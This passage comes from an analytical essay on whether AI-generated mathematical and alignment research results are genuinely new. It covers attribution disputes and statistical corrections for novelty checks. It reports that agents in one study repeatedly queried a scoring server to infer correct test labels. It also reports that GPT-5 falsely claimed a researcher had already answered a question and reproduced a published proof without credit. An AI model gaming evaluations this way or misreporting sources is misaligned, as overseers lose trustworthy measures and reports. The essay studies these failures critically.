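Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem in much the same way in 2015, to show that for any fixed *k*, the number *n* + *k* divides this quantity for almost all *n*. The AI proof lets *k* grow with *n* and deals with a larger divisor. When forum members asked Pomerance about it, he replied that his argument should extend to a similar result with one more lemma, which was identical to a lemma in the AI's proof. He then wrote up the extension and proved very similar theorems. The theorem therefore seems to be new, but a specialist who had a reason to look could have found it easily.

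For Problem #281, by contrast, the AI found a new proof of a theorem that was already in the literature. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem and considered the proof "rather different" from earlier ones. Feng and colleagues now list the result as redundant with the literature, though they agree that the AI's proof differs from the published one.

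### A proof that matched a published one

Experts can also overlook a prior source for a question in their own field. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking the model about a coding theory problem that had interested them for years.

The problem can be described using a class of *n* students and lists of pairs of those students. A list covers a group if it contains an odd number of the pairs within the group. The goal is to find the smallest number of lists needed for every group of two or more students to be covered by at least one list. For three students, a single list of all three pairs is enough, because each group of two contains one listed pair and the whole class contains three. In coding theory, the lists are called parity checks, and the answer measures how much redundancy a certain kind of code needs.

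A simple argument with random lists shows that about *n* lists are always enough. GPT-5 first produced several faulty proofs that fewer would not be enough, along with a false claim that one of the two researchers had already asked the question on a website and received this answer. When they challenged it, it produced a short and elegant proof that at least *n*/2 lists (rounded down) are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then showed, without the model, that exactly that many are enough, which settled the problem.

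They soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton University had posted the same answer almost three years earlier. Alon constructed the lists differently, but his proof that no smaller number would do was exactly the one GPT-5 had given. They conclude that the model appears to have reproduced Alon's proof without identifying the source.

GPT-5 most likely recalled the argument from Alon's paper, but the evidence doesn't quite prove it. The argument depends on a classical theorem that any expert could apply, and in other attempts GPT-5 started from the same formulation but reached only weaker bounds. Either incomplete recall or independent work could explain that pattern. When the researchers later asked a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper and the theorem. As with the novelty judges, asking about the source produced information that asking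 for the answer had not.

Another experiment in the same collection suggests original work by the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro on a recent paper about how large the steps of a standard optimisation method can be before a certain property fails. The first version of the paper proved the property for step sizes up to 1, in suitable units, and a second version raised this to 1.75, the best possible value. Bubeck gave the model only the first version and asked for an improvement. It reached 1.5 with a different proof from the second version's, and its log showed no web search. If it had been copying, it would probably have reached 1.75. A weaker result with its own proof can therefore be better evidence of original work than a complete answer that matches a published one line for line.

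### The ten results of August 2026

In the parity-check case, both the bound and its proof were old. Critics of OpenAI's August announcement complained instead that some of its new theorems used other people's recent ideas without proper credit.

OpenAI first wrote that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Willison (2026) quoted this line the same day, in *1st August 2026*, and remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains more broadly that such evidence often leaves out facts such as the number of attempts and "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature".

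One of the two disputed results concerns packing balls in many dimensions. Mathematicians don't know the greatest possible density, so they look for upper bounds on it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, the new bound is the first general improvement since 1978. Scientific American reports that the key argument came from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented it as its own.

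The other is about groups, which are sets of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. A group is *sofic* if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Since 1999 mathematicians had wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model, Astra, constructed one that is not. The key step in the construction combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-authored. Francesco Fournier-Facio was stunned by the result until he studied it closely, and he argues, based on these papers, that people were not stuck on the problem.

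OpenAI's original statement gave a false impression of both results, because specialists had been making progress toward them. It could still be literally true, since nobody had lowered the bound or found such a group in the previous decade.

Adding the missing citation to an announced result shows whether anything in the result is new. Erdős's 1977 paper leaves nothing new in the claim about #333. Alon's paper leaves Guruswami and Gopalan with only a second way of constructing the lists. But OpenAI would still have a bound that Miller's paper did not contain after crediting Miller for the argument, and it would still have the first known group that is not sofic after crediting Thom.

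The missing credit is still a serious fault, and it makes the results less impressive, because a model that takes only the last step of a proof has done less than one that takes every step. But the ingredients for the group had been in print for seven years, in papers that the leading specialists knew, and none of those specialists had successfully combined them. Thom, who might have had grounds for complaint, published a summary of the proof and called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

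OpenAI defended its standards of attribution but dropped the disputed line. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* now describes each result as resolving or making substantial progress on "a long-standing open problem". On the same page, OpenAI says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. Its remarks on attribution there concern credit between people and AI. It rejects claiming human authorship for an AI-generated proof, but doesn't discuss credit to earlier papers.

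OpenAI addressed this more directly in its next large release, in October. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, set up a procedure for revising papers and their citations, and promised better citations in future releases.

### Unpublished drafts

All the sources so far were public, and a determined search could in principle have found them. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is about work that had not been published.

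On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that fluid speeds governed by these equations can become infinite in a finite time, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. *From Solvers to Research* reports that about 10,000 AI agents exchanged some 2.7 million messages over 88 hours during the effort. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the closely related Euler equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports Buckmaster's charge that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing it. Buckmaster had also used the company's coding tool in the two months before the result, and OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

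A private draft could affect a result in two ways. The developer might train a model on the draft author's chats, or the developer's staff might hear that a particular approach was working and direct their agents to try it. That hint alone might save an enormous amount of searching, even if the draft's text never entered a model. Examining the training data would not reveal the hint, because it would be in the agents' instructions.

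Outsiders can't settle which account is right. OpenAI could support its denial with a dated record of the model's training data and the full instructions to its agents. *From Solvers to Research* cautions that the two teams' announcements concern different equations, and that release dates alone don't decide priority. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that speeds can become infinite with no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. The proof shows that their research was productive, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI knew in the summer.

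Even if Buckmaster is right, nobody had published OpenAI's theorem before September. The dispute is over who deserves credit for the method and whether the agents found it without help. Both questions matter to anyone who cites the result as evidence that AI can do research alone.

Unpublished work can also make a good test. The First Proof project collects research problems that mathematicians have solved without ever posting the solutions online. Tao reports that expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems in the second batch. The systems used models publicly available in late May 2026. This is strong evidence that the models can find proofs without a published solution to copy, as long as the contributors kept their drafts private. A contributor who had polished a proof with a chatbot could spoil the test without knowing it. In the third batch, the project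 scored attribution separately from correctness, so a system could lose marks for the kind of fault Miller complained about.

### Problems that many people were watching

Everyone could plausibly have overlooked a solution to #333, because hardly anyone cared about the problem. That is less plausible for the unit distance problem, number 90 on Bloom's list. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with far more such pairs.

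Mathematicians had tried to solve the problem for 80 years, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Anyone who published a partial result during that time had to find the best existing result, so they and their reviewers would all have had to miss an earlier complete solution. Its author would also have had to keep quiet about solving a famous problem, or not realize they had solved it.

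It remains conceivable that an earlier solution exists in another field's journal under another name, as happened with #515. The AI's proof does use tools from a distant field, algebraic number theory. But many experts examined the argument after the announcement, including nine mathematicians who wrote a companion paper, and nobody seems to have found an earlier solution. Tim Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it.

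Quanta Magazine reports that within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved the result, and a group that included Bloom had used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture. This is further evidence that the approach was not already both published and widely understood, because mathematicians would then have had good reason to use it earlier.

Bloom's opinion carries weight because he has criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI progress. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, he and Adamczewski say that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for the unit distance problem and for #146 and #183, two of the problems behind OpenAI's August results. All three were famous and the subject of numerous papers, and they call the solution of these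 problems "a watershed moment".

The Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem from 1939, concerns when a system of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In July 2026 Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample and credited its discovery to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a proof checker confirmed it within a day. Anyone with a computer can test such a formula, so an earlier counterexample would have settled the problem as soon as a specialist saw it.

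The Riemann hypothesis is perhaps the most closely watched problem in mathematics. It dates from 1859 and says that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, all have real part 1/2. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. Tao notes that mathematicians with a public email address receive a steady stream of supposed proofs, but those are wrong, and it is very hard to imagine that a correct one had gone unrecognised. Specialists follow even partial progress closely. When OpenAI's October release excluded zeros with real part greater than 7/8 for a family of related functions, specialists could immediately compare the result with a well-known record of earlier bounds.

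So AI has produced new mathematics. Its proofs are often assembled from known parts. For example, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture uses number fields and an established argument named after Golod and Shafarevich. But human proofs also use earlier theorems, and nobody considers a theorem old for that reason. A theorem is old if somebody has already proved it, or if it follows so directly from a published result that any specialist would see it at once.

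Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a spectrum for this reason. At one end a model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other it combines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They add that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Such a proof would be new, though it might contain no significant new idea, and experts may need time to tell how much of it is original.

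To measure how often AI can solve prominent problems, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. The low scores partly reflect the small budget and the requirement to write every proof in Lean, and OpenAI's larger efforts have achieved much more.

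The argument from closely watched problems is weaker for problems that fewer people were watching. OpenAI's October release contains 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems that the company gave its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that these cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within days because of a sign error, not because anyone had found an earlier proof. An overlooked solution is unlikely for most of the 90. The other 282 are less prominent, so readers still need to know who searched the literature for earlier solutions and how thoroughly.

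## Estimating how many apparently new ideas already exist

Searching thoroughly for a source behind every machine-generated idea would take too long. But researchers who know a novelty check's error rates can estimate how many known ideas it missed, without finding any of them. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

### Correcting the share of rejected ideas

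Let *d* be the share of ideas in a batch that have a prior source, *s* the check's catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The check rejects the known ideas it catches, which make up *sd* of the batch, and some new ideas by mistake, which make up *f*(1 − *d*). The total share it rejects, *r*, is therefore

*r* = *sd* + *f*(1 − *d*)

Solving for *d* gives

*d* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Suppose a check catches 51% of known ideas, never rejects a new one, and rejects 12 proposals out of 100. Then *d*, the share of proposals that are known, is 0.12/0.51, or about 24%, and about half of those known proposals are among the 88 that passed.

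The share of known ideas among those that pass is

*d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

The next table applies this formula to several novelty checks. Every row is an illustration that assumes 24% of the ideas are already known, the share Gupta and Pruthi confirmed in their 50 documents. The error rates come from the tests of novelty checks on disguised copies and generated ideas. Nobody measured the false-alarm rate in the first row, so it is set to zero.

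| Assumed check | *s* | *f* | Known ideas among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a live search | 0.51 | 0 | 13% |
| CLAIMNOV, with the source always in the collection | 0.97 | 0.015 | 1% |
| CLAIMNOV, if a search finds the source half the time | 0.485 | 0.015 | 14% |
| CLAIMNOV, at its catch rate for generated ideas that a model had matched to a paper | 0.18 | 0.015 | 21% |

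An excellent judge with a mediocre search does no better than the older model in the first row. At the lowest catch rate, the check hardly helps, since 24% of the ideas would be known without it. The lowest catch rate is uncertain because annotators agreed with only some of the matches used to estimate it.

### When the correction fails

The correction underestimates the number of known ideas if the catch rate was measured on ideas, such as disguised copies, that are easier to catch than those in the batch. Si and colleagues' system rejected about 1% of its proposals. If its check caught 51% of known ideas with no false alarms, only about 2% of the proposals would have been known. Yet in Gupta and Pruthi's study, 7 of the 36 fresh proposals (19%) had confirmed sources even though they had passed that check.

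The 24% in the table is also a share of documents that had already passed their systems' own checks, so the table shows what would remain after a second check. If the second check works much like the first, it will probably miss many of the same ideas, and the true shares would be higher than those shown.

The correction also becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. Liu and colleagues measured *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.96 for Si and colleagues' check. At those values, a rejection rate of 97% implies that 25% of the ideas are known and a rate of 98% implies 50%, so a slightly unusual batch could double the estimate.

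Even with a good check, the estimate has sampling error from three sources: the batch, the known ideas used to measure *s*, and the new ideas used to measure *f*. In the notation used here, the formula that Lee and colleagues derive for the standard error of *d* is

√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *d*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *d*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁] / (*s* − *f*)

where *n* is the number of ideas in the batch, *n*₀ the number of new test ideas and *n*₁ the number of known ones. Suppose a check with *s* = 0.51 and *f* = 0.015 runs on 1,000 proposals, 24% of which are known. If researchers had measured its error rates on 480 known ideas and 400 new ones, the 95% interval would extend about 5 percentage points either side of the estimate. With only 40 known ideas, it would extend about 9.

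The 24% comes from a small sample. If the 50 documents were a random sample and the experts made no mistakes, 12 cases in 50 would give a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 37%. For the first check in the table, the share of known ideas among those that pass would then range from 7% to 22%. The 36 fresh proposals alone give an interval for *d* of about 10% to 35%. These intervals don't account for the larger doubts about how the documents were chosen and whether the experts missed sources.

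### Effect on the comparison with people

In Si and colleagues' study, the machine-written ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, 0.80 points higher than the human ideas, which averaged 4.84. On the review form, a score of 1 means that many existing ideas are the same, and a 3 means that one can find very similar ideas. A reviewer who knew the earlier work that an idea repeated might reasonably give it a 2.

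As an illustration, assume that 24% of the machine ideas had a source the reviewers missed, and that these ideas had scored as well as the others. Rescoring them at 2 gives a new machine average of

0.76 × 5.64 + 0.24 × 2 = 4.77

The lead has gone, and the human ideas are very slightly ahead. Any share above 22% would have this effect.

The result depends on both assumptions. All three reviewers gave "Semantic Resonance" a 6, so at least one rediscovery scored above average. But reviewers may have partly recognised other rediscoveries and already given them lower scores. If the rediscoveries had averaged 4, rescoring them at 2 would leave the AI-generated ideas 0.32 points ahead.

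The calculation also corrects only one side. If a share *a* of the machine ideas and a share *h* of the human ideas have missed sources, and each group's known ideas had scored its average before being rescored at 2, the machine lead becomes

0.80 − 3.64*a* + 2.84*h*

This table gives the lead for a few assumed shares. A minus sign means that the human ideas are ahead.

| Known machine ideas | No known human ideas | 10% of human ideas known | 24% of human ideas known |
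|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 24% | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 37% | −0.55 | −0.26 | 0.13 |

If 24% of the machine ideas already exist, the machine ideas still score higher than the human ideas as long as at least 3% of the human ideas also already exist. If the two shares are equal, most of the difference in scores remains. Whether hidden sources explain the machine ideas' higher scores therefore depends heavily on how often people propose ideas that already exist.

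### How often people repeat earlier work

*Re-inventing Willis* lists mathematical models that scientists discovered more than once. One is the branching process, in which each member of a population leaves a random number of descendants. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s, Galton and Watson in the 1870s, and at least five other individuals or groups between 1922 and 1947. The same mathematics applies to the survival of family names and to neutrons in a chain reaction, so people in different fields had little reason to read one another's work. The paper also lists Barabási and Albert's famous 1999 model of growing networks as a rediscovery of a process that Herbert Simon published in 1955.

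These cases are on the list because somebody noticed the repetition, so they can't show how common it is. The same is true of most research on *multiple discovery*, in which several people make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science and that lone discoveries are the exception. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compare four collections of such cases:

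- Merton's own, with 264 cases.
- The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's, with 1,434 cases, which took a decade of manual searching.
- A set of 880 from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, based on how similar the proteins are.
- Their own set of 624, which they found with citation data and a language model.

Calculating a rate would also require the number of ideas that nobody else had, which no collection includes. The newest collection starts from 12,564 highly cited papers that each displaced an older paper, so it covers breakthroughs, which are very different from proposals written in ten days. It also uses a looser standard than a part-for-part match. Li and colleagues count Church's and Turing's work of the 1930s as a multiple discovery because both reformulated Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but an expert looking for a part-for-part match might not, since Church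 used lambda calculus and Turing used an imaginary machine.

Simultaneous discovery is also different from repeating a paper that has been in print for years. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) uses embeddings to find simultaneous discoveries. People then annotated 80 papers and found that 34 were independent discoveries, while in another 30 the same authors had spread their findings over several papers. But all 34 mention the competing work, so this method finds rediscoveries that the authors knew about by the time they published, rather than hidden ones.

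Peer reviews provide more suitable data for the comparison. Liu and colleagues searched about 8,300 reviews from the 2022 and 2023 ICLR conferences for cases where a reviewer attributed one of a paper's contributions to earlier work. Annotators examined 100 of these disputes and judged 59 to be genuine. Human researchers evidently submit work that is partly already known fairly often. However, a dispute over one contribution doesn't make the whole idea old, and ICLR accepted 62 of the 160 disputed papers that the team used.

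The only comparable percentages for human work are the 0.8% to 6.3% that Gupta and Pruthi extracted from older peer reviews. The 3% that would preserve a machine lead falls inside that range. If those reviewers, who weren't searching for sources, caught one in four cases and made no false accusations, the true shares would be 3% to 25%. One in four is a guess, because nobody has measured how often ordinary reviewers catch such cases.

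There is no usable estimate of how often research proposals written by people repeat earlier work. They may do so much less often than AI-generated proposals, or about as often.

### A matched search

A better study would search for the sources of human and machine proposals with equal effort, without telling the searchers who wrote what. It could work like this:

1. Collect human and machine proposals on the same topics, and give them the same template, style and length.
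2. Mix in test cases, some of them disguised copies of existing papers and others ideas that earlier searches suggest are new.
3. Give each proposal to two experts who work separately, with the same search tools, time limit and instruction to find the closest earlier work.
4. Ask other experts, who also don't know the authors, to compare each proposal with the papers found.
5. Estimate the catch rate and false-alarm rate separately for each group, and correct each group's share.

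Si and colleagues have shown how to do most of the first step. Gupta and Pruthi trained a very simple program to tell machine-written titles from human ones by their words, and it was right 94.2% of the time. Their human titles came from published papers, which may have made the task easier. Titles would still need special care, because an expert who noticed the same pattern would no longer be blind to which ideas came from a machine.

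The human ideas should also be at the same stage of development as the machine ideas. Si and colleagues also planned to compare their system's ideas with papers accepted at a 2024 conference. Using accepted papers would make the human rediscovery rate look too low, because peer reviewers have already removed some known ideas.

Both groups also need the same rule about dates. Gupta and Pruthi's experts could count work only up to April 2024, while Si and colleagues' reviewers could count anything online before July. A test of whether ideas are new to the world should search everything published before each proposal was written.

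The last step uses separate error rates for machine and human ideas because machine ideas may have more obscure sources. Suppose again that 30 of 100 proposals in each group are already known, and that searchers find the sources of 10 machine proposals and 20 human ones. The pooled catch rate is 50%, and correcting both groups with it gives estimates of 20% known for the machines and 40% for the people. This doubles the false difference from 10 points to 20. Using separate catch rates of one third and two thirds gives the correct estimate of 30% for both groups.

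This happened in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which used LLM judges to mark two language models' answers to biology questions. The judges were much better at marking one model than the other, and one comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring *s* − *f* separately for each model before relying on a shared correction.

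The disguised copies among the test cases would still make the catch rate look too high. Having two experts search for sources for each proposal helps with this. Suppose the first finds sources for 20 machine proposals and the second for 18, with 12 proposals in common. The first expert found 12 of the second's 18, a catch rate of about two thirds. If the first expert's 20 are about two thirds of the total, that suggests about 30 proposals have sources. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and releasing animals and then counting how many they catch again. The estimate is too low if some sources are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, but researchers can calculate it for each group without knowing in advance which proposals have sources.

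The study would need to be larger than the earlier ones. Suppose it had 49 proposals in each group, as in Si and colleagues' study, and experts found sources for 24% of machine ideas and 12% of human ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 27 percentage points. If those were the true rates, the study would need about 160 proposals per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If two experts each spent two hours searching for sources for each of the 320 proposals, the searches would take about 1,300 hours. The experiments in Si and colleagues' follow-up study took more than three times as long.

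## What the problem means for claims about automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and to check that they do. Some of it involves experiments, such as training a model to stop flattering its users, and some relies on argument, such as working out how a system much smarter than its developers might get past their tests. Few people do this work, and AI companies hope to hand much of it to AI.

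In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains why automating this research may be necessary. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, they will probably run out of time. Carlsmith would first aim for AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, then use it to work out how to build more powerful AI safely.

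Some alignment research is easier to check than the rest. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, people only have to see whether a measurement improved. In normal science they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can only think and argue, and Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such work. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies that gave AI agents a number to raise. It calls these agents, which propose and test methods for making models safer, *automated alignment researchers* (AARs).

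### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this in advance, researchers let a weak model play the part of the people. The weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

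The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, its student 65%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this problem. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents ran their own experiments, shared their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 within five days. That took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

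The researchers' score of 0.23 shows how well some published methods do after a week of tuning. It is weak evidence of what people could invent, because the researchers weren't trying to invent anything. The agents could also send answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them practise on the test set. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose.

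Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. According to the summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that they applied it badly, and add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

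### An "alien" idea with a familiar name

Anthropic asks in the summary how inventive the methods were and answers with these transfer tests, but an old method can also transfer well. Wen and colleagues describe most of the ideas as simple and intuitive and a few as "alien", and they suggest that agents could find ideas humans would not have considered. They report no search for earlier versions of any of the winning methods.

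Their one example of an alien idea, Overlap Density, scored 0.75. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) introduced a measure with the same name for the same problem 16 months earlier.

Spam filtering illustrates their idea. Suppose a weak filter detects spam only by the word "lottery", and we use its labels to train a stronger filter that could also learn to recognise forged senders. The weak filter correctly labels spam that has both features. From these messages, the strong filter can learn about forged senders and then catch spam that never mentions a lottery. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both the easy pattern and the hard one. The higher it is, the more the strong filter can outperform the weak one.

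| | Shin and colleagues | The agents' version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Train a strong model on a weak model's labels | The same |
| Examples to look for | Those with both an easy and a hard pattern | Those whose weak label fits the strong model's internal picture of the data |
| Scoring | Set aside examples the weak model is unsure about, then see how closely the others resemble them | Combine four signals, such as whether similar examples have the same label |
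| Selection | Favor data sources with the most overlap | Keep the top-scoring half of the examples |

"Semantic Resonance" was an old method with a new name. Overlap Density reuses an existing name, but the method is partly different. The agents' version leaves out the search for the hard pattern, which was central to the earlier method. It would probably get a 3 on Gupta and Pruthi's scale, for decent similarity without an exact match.

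The name is still hard to explain as coincidence. The paper had been public for more than a year, so Claude may well have trained on it. Wen and colleagues also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and one of these could have contained a hint. Either way, they chose this example to show how strange the agents' ideas could be, and at least part of it had already been published, although it was new to the judges.

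The other methods also have recognisable parts. The highest-scoring one that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It combines a published technique for finding signs of truth in a model's internal activity with evolution strategies, a decades-old way of improving a program by random changes. Another uses a statistical procedure from the 1970s to estimate how often the teacher is wrong. "MDL Curriculum" trains first on the examples the teacher is most confident about, which is close to one of the four methods the researchers had already tuned by hand. These combinations may be new, but the study gives no way to tell.

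### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, came out in August. It covers ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. For each behavior, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

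A method's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combine the scores by taking their geometric mean, so 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6, and a benchmark that doesn't improve brings the combined score to zero. The best methods' combined scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people score it.

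For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which the agents had not practised on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to Petri, an auditing tool in which another model generates situations to provoke the bad behavior. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When one team had a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and did worse than no training on a third.

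The fixes lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check for lost abilities did not flag these drops because its samples were too small to distinguish them from chance.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their methods, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities, which is unsurprising because a method that fails to improve one benchmark gets no credit for improving the others. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison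 for the same reasons.

A chart in Anthropic's announcement makes the agents' advantage over humans look larger than it was. It shows agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and humans closing 20%. The 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. The best agent method did about 20% better than the best human one.

### What "human ideas did not help" means

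Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs, each from its own human proposal, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, teams given five human ideas began with a wider range of methods than teams given one idea, but lost this advantage within about 20 attempts. Teams given no human idea finished slightly ahead.

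Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. They also point out that all the runs read the same literature, so the experiment doesn't test whether human ideas help. Even the agents without a human proposal had a survey full of human proposals, written up as recipes with the settings needed to reproduce them, so the experiment tests only whether one more idea makes a difference. When the team withheld the survey in a run without internet access, the share of the gap closed for sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%, but these were single runs and the difference could be chance.

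The agents evidently relied on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Anthropic says in its announcement that the agents "converged on methods favored in the research literature", which is a much more modest description than "alien".

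The winning method for deception, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", shows how this works. It trains a model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The best human proposal for deception did the same. Both write-ups cite an earlier paper on this kind of consistency training, and the agent describes its method as an extension of that work. The agent added pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. The agent disclosed this source, but it gave the paper's correct identification number with the wrong title and year, so a reader who searched by title might not find it.

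### A search, by judges from one family

Unlike the April team, Chen and colleagues did check for prior versions. Three Claude models with web search looked for earlier work on each idea, named the papers they compared it with, and scored it twice from 1 to 100. *Dissimilarity* measures how far an idea is from existing methods, and *surprise* how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it. Chen and colleagues report these averages for the seven failures with human proposals:

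| | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human proposals (30) | 45 | 42 |
| Typical agent ideas (30) | 37 | 33 |
| Winning agent methods (7) | 42 | 36 |

On the dissimilarity scale, a score of 21 to 40 means an idea is a close variant of a known method. A score of 41 to 60 means it resembles existing techniques but has a substantial part or combination that no single earlier method contains. The typical agent idea is therefore a close variant, and the winners are just inside the 41-to-60 band. The human ideas scored highest. This is the opposite of Si and colleagues' result, perhaps because these judges had to search before they scored.

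The scores have the weaknesses of any automatic novelty check. Chen and colleagues do not report the judges' catch rate or false-alarm rate, and no human expert repeated the search. Zyskind's results suggest that recent models may also make new ideas sound too familiar. The report gives averages but not the closest earlier paper for each winner, so readers can't check the matches. It also leaves out the winners for the three failures without human proposals.

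In a separate experiment, an agent could train a method only if a judge scored it above 60 for surprise. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Some of that rise may come from better wording, because agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, and repeated rewriting to surprise the judge may produce a disguised copy. The methods did change in some respects, though, since they performed differently under Petri. The "novel" method was much safer than the ordinary one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

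### Three claims to keep apart

Readers of studies like these could come away believing any of three things:

- **The method works.** It makes a model safer, or teaches it better, than the alternatives do.
- **The method is new.** Nobody had published it before.
- **The agents could solve problems that nobody has solved.** Given an open question in alignment, they would find an answer.

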